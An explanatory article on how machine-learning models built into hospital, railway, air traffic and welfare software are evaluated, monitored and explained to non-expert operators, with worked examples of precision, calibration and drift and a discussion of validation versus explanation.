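# Explaining and evaluating machine-learning models built into operational decision support

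## Models built into operational software, and the people who use them

An embedded model is a trained machine-learning model that runs inside the software people use for their work. Developers fit it to past records, such as hospital admissions, train faults or flights, instead of writing rules for it, so that it can estimate something not yet known about a new case. Hospitals, railways, banks, air traffic services and public agencies use such models to rank, flag or recommend, and leave the decision to a person, called the operator, who may be a nurse, dispatcher, controller or caseworker. Most operators know their own work very well but have no training in machine learning, so researchers call them non-expert end users.

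Building a model into operational software creates two practical problems. Somebody has to measure how often the model is right, and keep measuring as conditions change. They also have to decide how much of the model's working to show an operator who may have a minute to accept or reject its output. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining models, but disagree about who should receive the explanations and whether the explanations help.

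### How a model's output reaches the operator

The simplest output is a score. eCARTv5, an early warning score for hospital wards, uses a patient's demographics, vital signs, laboratory values and documentation to estimate the risk that the patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. According to *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, the developers fitted the model to data from 901,491 admissions at seven hospitals and then tested it at 21, in part on patients admitted in 2023 and 2024. Software can rank cases by score in a list that staff work through from the top, or it can interrupt staff with an alert whenever a score passes a set threshold.

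*Augmenting train maintenance technicians with automated incident diagnostic suggestions* (Tod, Bruggeman and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that classifies train incidents on the Belgian railways by probable technical cause, using event traces recorded by onboard equipment. Technicians receive a suggested diagnosis on a phone, tablet or laptop as soon as someone declares an incident. Designated maintenance experts supply the actual diagnosis, and the developers use it to refine the model.

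A new and much larger example is SMART, a recommendation tool for air traffic control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, launched it at three airports around Washington on 21 September 2026. According to the FAA, the tool analyses schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace conditions to predict traffic flows and find conflicts in advance. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that its display includes 200 data streams and that FAA staff and local facility leadership are to review every suggestion before anyone acts on it. The users are traffic managers, who plan routes and schedules across the airspace, not the controllers who keep aircraft apart. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), the head of the company that built SMART said, "The machine never makes a decision."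 The controllers' union said in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) that it had no part in the design, testing or implementation.

Other air traffic models have more limited outputs. COAST, a service of the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, supplies target distances that approach and tower controllers use. *Machine learning, Artificial Intelligence and air traffic management* (2018), by the British provider NATS, describes a weekly forecast of likely safety events in its London terminal operation, which staff at its Swanwick centre have received since March 2017.

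Sometimes the trained model sits so deep in the software that the operator never sees its output. DB InfraGO, which manages Germany's rail infrastructure, is piloting an assistant that recommends decisions to train dispatchers, such as which of two trains should go first at a junction. Zieger and Richta (2025) explain in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* that a mathematical optimiser has 60 seconds to search for the plan with the least total delay at passenger stops, weighted by train priority. The trained model only predicts speed profiles for some trains, as hints that help the optimiser search faster. The software then discards any plan it cannot prove to be within 10% of the best possible one.

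DB InfraGO considered having a trained model find the plan itself but decided against it. The company must treat all train operators alike, and Zieger and Richta argue that a "black box" makes it hard to explain why the algorithm chose a plan or to prove that the plan is optimal. However, they also call the commercial solver in their own system a black box. The optimiser's main benefit to the company was a guaranteed limit on how far the plan can be from optimal, rather than an explanation of the plan.

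The way a recommendation reaches the operator also affects whether it is followed. In the pilot, it appears in a separate window. The dispatcher reads it, looks up the trains in the main control system and, if the idea seems sensible, telephones the signal setter who must carry it out. Richta (2025) reports that dispatchers around Frankfurt followed 7,183 recommendations on merging trains and did not follow 3,048, a rate of about 70%. Zieger and Richta say that the telephone procedure itself causes recommendations to lapse, especially when there are many conflicts at once. The operator of a busy junction may have run out of time, so the other 30% should not be read as disagreement. Trackopedia's *Latest news on railway lines, railway infrastructure, track technology* gives the end of 2027 as the date for building the tool into dispatchers' workstations.

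A high rate of following also doesn't prove that the tool works well, because overreliance, the habit of following a model's output when it is wrong, would also raise it. Richta's slides report that trains running as the assistant proposed improved their relative position by about 100 seconds on average, though results varied widely between locations. But dispatchers chose which proposals to follow, so some of that gain may come from their choosing the easy cases.

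### Four audiences

Developers build and train the model, and they need to know whether it performs on cases it has not seen. They usually test it on data kept out of training, as Duckworth, Burns and colleagues (2025) did in *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay*. Their model estimates, when a patient enters hospital in Southampton, which of four levels of care the patient will need on leaving. They held back 9,177 hospital stays from patients who had no stays in the training data, and a further 6,221 stays from the final three months of the data. Both tests used past records; the model was not guiding live decisions.

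Once a model is in use, a monitoring team tracks its inputs, outputs and errors to assess whether it still works and whether to repair or withdraw it. In a small organisation the developers may also do the monitoring, but it is a different job. Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex*, plan for trained models in the control system of a particle accelerator. They treat development, deployment and operation as separate phases, and work returns to an earlier phase when problems appear in a later one. They explain that monitoring is needed because machine conditions often drift outside the range for which experts set up a controller. An expert then has to come to the control room, take measurements and derive new settings.

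Operators need to know whether to act on a model's output now, for this patient or this train. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI) Framework for Improving Trust*, by Sanchez Hernandez, Ayo and Panagiotakopoulos, gives some idea of what they want from a tool when making that decision. It reports a 2021 survey of 34 people in and around air traffic management, which found that false alarms and misses strongly lowered trust. Respondents said that knowing the reason for an error would help, but they would rather not have the errors. They preferred explanations built on the main factors, specific examples and visuals, and they wanted to know in which situations a tool was likely to perform badly. The sample is small and mixes controllers with consultants and software developers. The survey also covers only what people say they want, which may differ from what improves their decisions.

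Affected persons are the subjects of decisions made with the model's help, such as patients, loan applicants or benefit claimants. They ask whether the decision was right and fair, and how to contest it. On the German railway, the nearest equivalent is a train company whose service has to wait, and the Federal Network Agency checks the assistant's neutrality on behalf of such companies. In a statement quoted by KUNR, a Virginia congressman whose district includes one of the three Washington airports said the FAA should not use his constituents as "guinea pigs". His complaint is about evidence that the system is safe and about who agreed to try it, so explaining how SMART weighs wind and congestion would not answer it.

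De Bock, Coussement and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Operational Research*, divide the demands on a model in a similar way. They assign accuracy and speed to technical departments, understandable results to the organisation's decision-makers, and legal and ethical compliance to outside stakeholders. They also propose that people must first understand a result, then find that it fits expert intuition, before they can act on it. That order is open to doubt, since a technician who has no idea what set off an alert can still inspect the door because past alerts have usually been right.

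### Measuring a model: the maintenance desk

An invented example illustrates the basic measures. A maintenance desk at a train operator uses a model that scores every train each morning and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. A technician then decides whether to take the train out of service for inspection. The desk covers 10,000 train-days (one train on one day), 100 of which precede a failure.

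| | Failure follows | No failure follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| No alert | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the model detects, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of uneventful train-days on which it issues no alert, 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that are correct, 80 of 575, or about 14%.

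Both of the first two figures look respectable, and still six alerts in seven send the technician to a healthy train. The cause is the base rate, the share of train-days that precede a failure at all. Writing *p* for the base rate:

precision = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

When *p* is 1%, nearly all days are healthy, so even a 5% error rate on those days produces many false alerts. If failures were five times as common, the same model would give 400 correct alerts and 475 false ones, raising precision to about 46%. Accuracy, the share of all 10,000 verdicts that are correct, does not reveal this problem. The desk's model scores just under 95%, while a model that never raised an alert would score 99%.

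The maintenance desk's invented figure of 7.2 inspections per failure found is not far from real figures in hospitals. *MultiCardioNet*, a paper on predicting deterioration in intensive care, cites a systematic review which found that hospital staff using traditional point-based warning scores had to evaluate 7.1 patients for each true case. With statistical and machine-learning models, they had to evaluate 4.9.

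Whether 14% is tolerable depends on the consequences of a false alert. An unnecessary intervention on an aircraft about to land is more serious than an unnecessary check of a train door. CORDIS, the European Commission's service for research results, reports early findings from a project on predicting go-arounds, in which an aircraft breaks off its landing. Controllers accepted that the model would miss some go-arounds, provided that those it did predict carried 90% confidence. If that means nine in ten alerts must be correct, a maintenance desk held to the same standard could have only eight false alerts alongside its 80 correct ones, which would require a specificity of about 99.9%. The usual way to increase specificity is to raise the alert threshold, which reduces sensitivity.

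A model's measured precision also depends on whether it is calculated per patient, per admission or per alert. *P-WIN deployment*, on a model that predicts critical deterioration in a paediatric intensive care unit, points out that evaluations of earlier systems calculated precision per patient or per admission. Clinicians, however, see alerts one at a time. A patient who sets off nine false alerts and one correct one may count as a single success in those evaluations, but staff will remember the nine false alerts.

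Two further measures assess the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. The first, discrimination, is how well the scores separate cases with the outcome from cases without it. It is commonly measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC). This equals the probability that a randomly chosen train-day before a failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen uneventful one, with ties counted as half. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Because AUC ignores the base rate, a model with a good AUC can still have very poor precision. One intensive-care model that *MultiCardioNet* cites has an AUC of 0.814, with a sensitivity of 85.3% and a specificity of 66.7%. On the maintenance desk, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 3,300 false alerts for 85 correct ones. Because average precision responds more to rare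 outcomes, Duckworth and colleagues report it alongside AUC.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the model gives 200 train-days a 10% risk, about 20 of them should precede a failure. A model can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. For example, halving every score from a well-calibrated model leaves the order of the trains, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but makes every stated risk half what it should be. This doesn't affect a ranked list, but it seriously misleads an operator who weighs the stated risk against the cost of cancelling a train.

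### When conditions change

All these figures describe a model's performance on its test data. Covariate drift is a change in the distribution of the model's inputs after deployment. The maintenance desk would see it if the company bought a new fleet or had an unusually hot summer. Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the true outcome. For example, a new supplier's door motors might draw the same current as the old ones but fail sooner, so a reading that used to be harmless would now indicate a higher risk of failure.

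Drift can be hard to classify in real cases. In the Southampton data, the mix of care levels shifted around March 2022, with more patients discharged at the second-lowest level and fewer at the highest. Duckworth and colleagues call this potential data drift and think a change in discharge policy is the likely reason. If they are right about the reason, this is concept drift, because a patient with the same record would now be discharged at a different level of care, and a team monitoring only the model's inputs would have missed the change. Methods for tracking accuracy after deployment are part of the case for relying on measured performance.

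### Kinds of explanation

A global explanation describes how a model behaves across many cases, and a local explanation accounts for one output. One global explanation from Southampton is that the way a patient arrived at hospital matters far more for predicting that they will need no onward care than for predicting any higher level of care. A nurse who asks why the model expects a particular patient to need a care home wants a local explanation.

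Many explanations of both kinds are feature attributions, sets of numbers that divide a model's output among its input features. SHAP, the family of methods that Duckworth and colleagues use, calculates these numbers from Shapley values, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. SHAP is a post-hoc method, meaning that it explains a model after training without changing it. A readable model doesn't need a separate explanation method because people can follow its structure directly. Examples include short scoring tables and additive models, which calculate a contribution from each input and add them up.

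With a post-hoc method, either the model or the explanation of it can be wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. An unfaithful explanation can still be clear, plausible and welcome to the operator.

### Five views and three questions

People who build, study and regulate these systems hold five views on what operators need. The first is that operators need a model whose accuracy someone has measured, and keeps measuring, in their own setting, and that reasons for individual outputs are irrelevant. The second is that operators who must accept or reject an output need the reasons for it when they decide. Supporters of readable models hold the third view, that operators should have a model they can follow directly rather than a separate explanation of one they cannot. The fourth is that explanations should go to the monitoring team, which has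 the training and time to use them to find faults, and that operators should have a model that someone else has checked. The fifth is that operators mainly need documentation of what the model can and cannot do, including when it tends to fail.

They disagree on three questions. The first is whether post-hoc explanations describe the model correctly. The case for readable models relies on the claim that they don't, while monitoring teams looking for faults need correct explanations as much as operators do. The second is whether operators decide better with an explanation than with the output alone, and in particular whether they reject more of the wrong outputs. The third is what people without machine-learning training take from an explanation. A maintenance technician might see "door-motor current" at the top of a faithful attribution and replace the motor, when the model had found only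 that trains with high readings tend to fail.

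## The case for relying on measured performance

Some researchers think that explanations invite mistakes like the technician's with the door motor, and that operators would be better off knowing how often a model's alerts are right. Holm (2023), who disagrees with this position, calls it the Validation View in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. Under this view, clinicians may use the output of a black box, a model whose workings nobody can follow, provided the model has met the safety and reliability standards for medicines and medical devices. The view's best-known defenders write about medicine, but most of what they recommend would also suit a maintenance desk.

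### The comparison with medicines

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still unsure why it helps. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London cited both drugs to argue that medicine already depends on treatments nobody can fully explain. He holds that an explanation is worth having when it rests on good causal knowledge. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will hold because they know the loads and materials well enough to simulate them. Knowledge of disease is far less complete, so a trial showing that a treatment works is better evidence than a plausible account of why it should.

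London also describes cases in which acting on a plausible theory harmed people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed they were wrong. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and retinol early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took them had more lung cancer and more deaths than the control group. London therefore rejects any general rule that favours simpler models. If the simpler model is less accurate, some patients will go undiagnosed, and someone has to show what patients gain in return.

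Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion from the failures of explanation methods. They think current methods are unlikely to create trust, transparency or fairness in decisions about individual patients, and that rigorous validation is a more direct way to achieve these goals. In a passage that Holm quotes, they ask for tests across many different populations, with evidence that patients' health improves and that marginalised groups do not fare worse. They accept explanations for some purposes, and *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends them for auditing and monitoring.

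Babic, Gerke and colleagues make the clearest objection to showing explanations to doctors in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). A post-hoc method typically fits a second, simpler model to the outputs of the black box. The simpler model can't match the black box perfectly, because then there would be no difference between them. A doctor who reads this approximation gets what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the black box works. They compare using a black box to prescribing a drug. Many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug, but they know that the US Food and Drug Administration approved it and that other experts keep examining it.

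*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) argues that people find it hard not to read an explanation causally, and that prior knowledge can make this more harmful. An explanation that agrees with what a clinician already believes may strengthen a wrong belief, while one that conflicts with clinical knowledge may lead the clinician to dismiss a model that works.

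The comparison with medicines is persuasive about explanations, but it sets a standard of evidence that few models have met. New drugs go through trials on patients, but Babic and colleagues report that, as of 2021, most medical devices based on machine learning had reached the American market by a route that requires substantial equivalence to an existing device and usually no clinical trial. A tablet also contains the same compound in every hospital, whereas a model's accuracy depends on local patients, equipment and record-keeping, all of which can change. London accepts the higher standard and would limit each model to validated tasks, compare it with existing practice in prospective trials, and audit it after deployment.

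### Checks before anyone relies on the model

The first check is local validation. The monitoring team runs the model on the organisation's own past records and compares its output with what happened. For example, *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested a model from Duke Health in the emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health.

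Small organisations may struggle to measure a model's performance precisely because they have few recorded failures. If the maintenance desk's records contain 100 failures and the model detects 80, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from roughly 71% to 87%. If the records contain only ten failures and the model detects eight, the interval runs from below 50% to above 90%, which is too wide for the desk to tell an excellent model from a poor one.

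The next step is silent running, in which the model scores live cases but nobody sees the scores. This exposes problems that don't show up in archived data. For instance, a technician may enter a morning reading at the end of a shift, and the archive makes it look as if the reading was available that morning. Silent running also shows how many alerts the model would raise, and because nobody responds to the alerts, they don't affect the outcomes.

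The team can then choose the threshold based on inspection capacity and costs. If the desk looks after 200 trains, its 10,000 train-days cover 50 days, and its 575 alerts average 11.5 a day. That is manageable if technicians have time for 12 inspections a day. If catching a failure saves ten times the cost of an inspection, alerts save money overall only when precision is above 10%. The desk's precision is slightly higher, at 14%.

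The next results to check are those for subgroups, because a good average can hide a group for which the model fails. Suppose 10 of the desk's 100 failures happen on an old class of train, and the model detects 3 of those 10 and 77 of the other 90. Overall sensitivity is 80%, but on the old trains it is 30%. Ten failures is a small sample, but even the upper end of the 95% interval, about 65%, is well below the fleet's average. A team that examines dozens of subgroups will find some that look bad by chance, so it should choose the important ones beforehand and confirm any unexpected result on new data.

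The last check is calibration. The team sorts train-days into bands by predicted risk and compares the predicted risk in each band with the share of train-days that were followed by a failure. If the predictions are consistently too high or too low, the team can rescale the scores.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known demonstration of why local validation matters is a test of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that causes organs to fail. Epic Systems built the model into its electronic health record software, and hundreds of American hospitals were using the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They tested it independently on 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The test was a retrospective cohort study covering December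 2018 to October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021).

Researchers who tested Epic's sepsis prediction model left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. A doctor who suspects sepsis may start treatment before the model raises an alert, and an alert at that point is correct but useless. The researchers measured an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's own information sheet.

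*Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a later review, gives the study's other main results as a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%. On those rounded figures, 1,000 hospital stays would include about 70 with sepsis. The model would raise alerts on about 190 stays, 23 of them correctly, and would miss the other 47 cases of sepsis. This is strong evidence for the defenders of validation, because explanations attached to alerts could not have revealed the missed cases, which produced no alerts.

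Part of the gap between Epic's figures and the researchers' came from the definition of sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A hospital therefore has to define what it wants to predict before it can measure how well a model predicts it.

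Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

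Those results describe the first version, a regression model with the same coefficients at every hospital. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that Epic released a second version in November 2022. The second version combines many decision trees, is trained on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis.

The second version is much better at distinguishing patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. However, the model still had low precision, would give staff many alerts, and varied considerably in performance between institutions. The paper advises hospitals to validate the model locally and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts.

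Epic now agrees that local validation helps. In a TechTarget report on a 2026 meta-analysis of Epic's prediction tools, Anuja Vaidya quotes a company spokesperson as saying that most of the studies in it tested first-generation models. The spokesperson added that its central finding, that such models benefit from local validation and customisation, matches the guidance Epic gives its customers. According to the four-system study, health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them internally, so many hospitals evidently don't follow such guidance.

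### Watching the model in use

Passing these checks shows that a model worked recently. If an unusually hot summer makes healthy door motors draw more current, the model's specificity might fall from 95% to 90%. It would still detect 80 of the 100 failures, but false alerts would double from 495 to 990 and precision would drop to 80 in 1,070, or about 7.5%, which is below the 10% at which alerts cover their cost.

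There are now 21.4 alerts a day, and technicians still have time for only 12 inspections. If they choose alerts at random, they will inspect about 56% of them and find 45 of the 80 failures the model detected. They would find more by starting with the highest scores, but some of the extra false alerts will still take up inspections and cause them to miss failures.

Control limits help a team notice such a change early. They mark the range a measure should stay within if only chance affects it, and teams often set them three standard deviations either side of the average. The desk expects about 80 alerts a week. If alerts were independent, the limits would be about 54 and 107, and the hot summer, with about 150 alerts a week, would cross the upper limit immediately. But the same train tends to get similar scores on successive days, so weekly counts will vary more than this calculation assumes.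 The team should estimate the real variation from silent running and set wider limits.

A fall in sensitivity is much harder to notice. The desk has only about 14 failures a week, so a drop in sensitivity from 80% to 60% would reduce weekly detections from about 11 to about 8, a difference that could easily be chance. The team would need to combine more than a month of results to be reasonably sure of catching the drop. When outcomes are rare, a monitoring team will usually notice extra false alerts long before extra misses, even though the misses may be more dangerous.

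When a metric crosses its limit, the team knows that something has changed but not what to do about it. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, gives the example of a shopping site where visits from younger users suddenly drop. The drift alert would look the same for any of three possible causes. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers explains the drop, the team can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger users behave, the team needs to retrain the model. If someone has altered the format of the data, the team needs to repair the software that feeds the model.

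On the maintenance desk, the team would first rule out a faulty sensor feed. It could then raise the threshold to bring precision back above 10%, though the model would miss more failures. Retraining on summer data makes sense if the heat is likely to return, and the retrained model has to go through the earlier checks again. If no threshold makes the alerts worth their cost, the team should withdraw the model until it has a better one. It helps to agree on these rules before launch, when nobody has to defend a system people are used to.

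### When outcomes are late or missing

So far the desk has learned within days whether a train failed. A hospital that predicts what care patients will need on leaving has to wait until they leave, and a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. The first outcomes are also unrepresentative. Patients with simple needs probably go home sooner, so a hospital that judges its model on the first month's discharges will mostly see easy cases.

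One way to fill the gap is confidence-based performance estimation, which uses the model's own predicted probabilities in place of the missing outcomes. For *n* alerts with predicted probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

estimated precision = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

Suppose the model raises three alerts one morning, with failure risks of 30%, 10% and 5%. The expected number of correct alerts is 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.45, so estimated precision is 0.45 / 3, or 15%. If the model also gives 100 other trains an average risk of 0.1% and raises no alerts on them, the expected number of missed failures is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Estimated sensitivity is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.1), or about 82%. Three alerts are far too few for a useful estimate, but a team can do the same calculation over thousands of cases before knowing any of the outcomes.

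The estimate is only as accurate as the model's calibration. If the true risks of those three trains were half the stated ones, precision would be 7.5%, but the method would still report 15%. The hot summer would have this effect because a high current reading now indicates less risk than before, but the model still assigns it the old probability.

If the company moved more old trains onto the route and a given reading still indicated the same risk, the method's estimate would correctly reflect the new mix, provided the model was well calibrated for old trains. But if the relation between the readings and failure changes, which is called concept drift, the method can miss the problem entirely. A team that uses the method should therefore keep collecting at least a sample of real outcomes and compare them with the estimates.

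### When the response changes the outcome

Real outcomes can mislead too, because operators act on alerts, and when they prevent a failure, a correct alert looks like a false one. Suppose technicians inspect every train with an alert and repair all 80 that were about to fail. The records will then show 575 alerts that no failure followed and 20 failures that no alert preceded. Precision and sensitivity calculated from these records are both zero, even though the model flagged 80 of the 100 trains that were about to fail.

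Retraining on those records would be dangerous, since the new model would learn that trains with high current readings rarely fail. London discusses a medical example, a neural network trained to predict deaths from pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. Its developers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. But London argues that the network correctly ranked patients by their risk of dying under normal care, so a hospital could have used it to find those who needed more. It couldn't show who would be at risk without treatment, and he argues that nobody should have used it for that purpose.

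The desk could recover the missing information by counting worn motors instead of breakdowns, with technicians recording what they find at each inspection. This works only if technicians can recognise a part that is about to fail, and it covers only the trains they inspect. Another option is a holdout, a set of cases that the model scores but the organisation deliberately doesn't act on. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with people who run models in production. One participant described keeping a share of traffic as a control in this way, but teams elsewhere said that regulation or business risk prevented them from withholding action.

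A small holdout also provides little information. If the desk held back one alert in ten at random, it would withhold about 58 in 50 days, and about eight of those trains would break down with passengers aboard. The 95% interval around the estimate of precision would run from about 7% to 25%, which is barely narrow enough to distinguish the model's precision in spring from its precision in the hot summer. Most hospitals could not justify withholding sepsis alerts for so little information.

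It may be better to ask whether the organisation does better with the model than without it. The desk could introduce alerts at depots in random order and compare total breakdowns with and without them. That would measure the combined effect of the model and the people who respond to it, which is what the organisation cares about most. Both London and Babic and colleagues recommend prospective trials, which would measure the same combined effect for patients.

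### What monitoring teams track

Most organisations do much less than this. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues spoke to 37 people from banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce in seven sessions. In six sessions, participants reported tracking the distribution of the model's predictions, such as the share of cases it flagged. Participants in four sessions reported tracking outcomes such as prevented losses or customer satisfaction, and in only three did they report tracking accuracy when feedback was available. In four sessions, participants reported breaking their figures down by subgroup.

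The teams had good reason to watch the data so closely. In six of the seven sessions, the main cause of failure was faulty data, such as tables that had stopped updating. One team discovered after a few months that a filter had been excluding a quarter of its data. But a stable distribution of predictions doesn't show that the predictions are right, and several teams relied on other people to notice mistakes. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one participant told Leest and colleagues. Another said their model had retrained on a temporary event and performed worse when the event ended.

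The sample is small and self-reported, and it includes no hospital, railway or public agency. Broader reviews suggest similar habits, though. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry publications and found far more work on performance and drift than on fairness and other aspects of responsible use. Naveed and colleagues explain that teams often lack true outcomes and use drift as a substitute. But drift can be harmless, and the review of 94 studies notes that models can also fail without any visible drift. For hospitals, Naveed and colleagues cite an earlier review that found little evidence or practical guidance on monitoring the performance of medical AI.

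A serious weakness in the case for relying on measured performance is that many organisations don't check their models' accuracy. An operator who accepts an output without an explanation is trusting that somebody does. Defenders of the view can reply that these organisations should start checking. That is reasonable, but it is little help to a nurse who has to respond to an alert before the checks are in place.

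### The case on the screen

The main objection would apply even if every organisation monitored its models well. A precision of 14% describes 575 alerts taken together, but the technician has to decide what to do about one train. Holm makes the same point about patients, using an example from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch. A black box ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate and list the likely side effects, but cannot tell her why this treatment should suit her better than the alternatives. Holm argues that she needs to know this to share in the decision. He accepts that validation may be enough for medical decisions that don't depend on shared deliberation.

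Defenders of validation reply that much of what anyone knows about an individual case also comes from averages. A doctor prescribes a drug because it helped enough people in a trial, then adjusts for the patient's age or other illnesses using judgement that, as London points out, is often as opaque as a neural network. They add that a calibrated model at least adjusts in a way that others can test. The technician doesn't have to treat every alert as 14% likely to be right, because one train may have a stated risk of 40% and another 8%. The monitoring team can check whether trains with each score fail at the stated rate.

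The other reply is that an explanation may not provide what is missing. A list of influential inputs shows the doctor which facts affected the ranking, but not whether the operation would help this patient more than another treatment would. That is a causal question the model may never have addressed.

These replies work well for the maintenance desk, where the model assesses trains rather than people who might be owed a reason, and success means fewer breakdowns over many decisions. But a model that is well calibrated on average can still give an out-of-date risk for a particular train, for example if a technician fitted a new door motor last night and the model's data don't yet include the repair. To spot this, the technician has to know which data the model uses and how recent they are. Documentation could provide that information without explaining any individual output.

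The replies are weaker when the decision affects someone with a right to question it. In a 2025 review of the arguments for and against requiring explainability in medicine, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. Babic and colleagues also make an exception to their own argument for a hospital that has too few dialysis machines and uses predicted kidney damage to decide who gets one. They think the hospital should use a readable model from the start, even a less accurate one, because patients competing for treatment are entitled to know the rules.

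## The case for explaining each output to the operator

Suppose a technician fitted a new door motor last night, and the model, which has no record of the change, raises an alert. If the alert listed high motor current as the main reason, the technician would suspect that the model was still using readings from the old motor. A 40% risk with no reasons attached would not prompt that suspicion. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue in *Why Should I Trust You?* that people usually know enough about their own field to accept or reject a prediction once they see the reasoning behind it. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it. The doctor can then weigh this against everything else they know about the patient.

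People who favour explaining each output can agree that somebody should measure the model's accuracy. But if explanations help operators pick out even some of the maintenance desk's false alerts, the organisation gains something that validation can't provide. Only experiments can settle whether explanations help in this way.

### What operators can do with reasons

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see what operators do when a model's inputs are wrong. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a model that uses administrative records, such as a family's past contact with welfare services and the criminal justice system, to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, faulty database queries replaced some of the model's inputs with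 zeros, so some families had the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with those they should have seen. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it.

The workers had information about the call that the model lacked, and they could look up the family's records. The tool gave them only a score and, in the highest-risk cases, a label that made investigation the default. They overruled many wrong scores without being shown the reasons for those scores, which weakens the study as evidence that operators need explanations.

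Reasons might still have helped them find the fault. Suppose one of the zeros hid a parent's criminal record. A worker who saw "no criminal record" among the reasons for a low score, with the record open on another screen, would know what had gone wrong and could report it. Without that reason, a worker who distrusted the score would correct only that case, and the next family would also get a wrong score.

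A plain list of the model's inputs could expose the same error without any explanation method. That would be practical for a model with 20 inputs, but the hotline's administrative data contain hundreds of elements, and nobody can check them all during a call. A feature attribution shows the worker which few to check first. Attribution is less useful for noticing a fact the model never had. If last night's repair is missing from a list of the five most influential features, the technician can't tell whether the model lacked that information or gave it little weight.

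Reasons also help an operator contest a recommendation. A hotline worker who can show a supervisor that the score depends on an outdated record has a better case than one who simply disagrees with it.

Operators are also accountable for their decisions. *AI for human assessment* (2022) describes interviews with two professional assessors, who evaluate people partly by reviewing videos of sessions. The assessors expected problems with a system that gave only a final decision, because they could not explain that decision to a client who asked for reasons. They also said they would ignore the system's decision whenever they disagreed with it. They preferred a system that would pick out moments in the video relevant to their own judgement.

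*What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) reports similar wishes among ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. The clinicians saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which features had influenced a prediction so that they could compare it with their own judgement, especially when the two conflicted. They also wanted to know what the model had left out, such as part of a patient's history, and would accept a less accurate model if it was clear why it performed worse.

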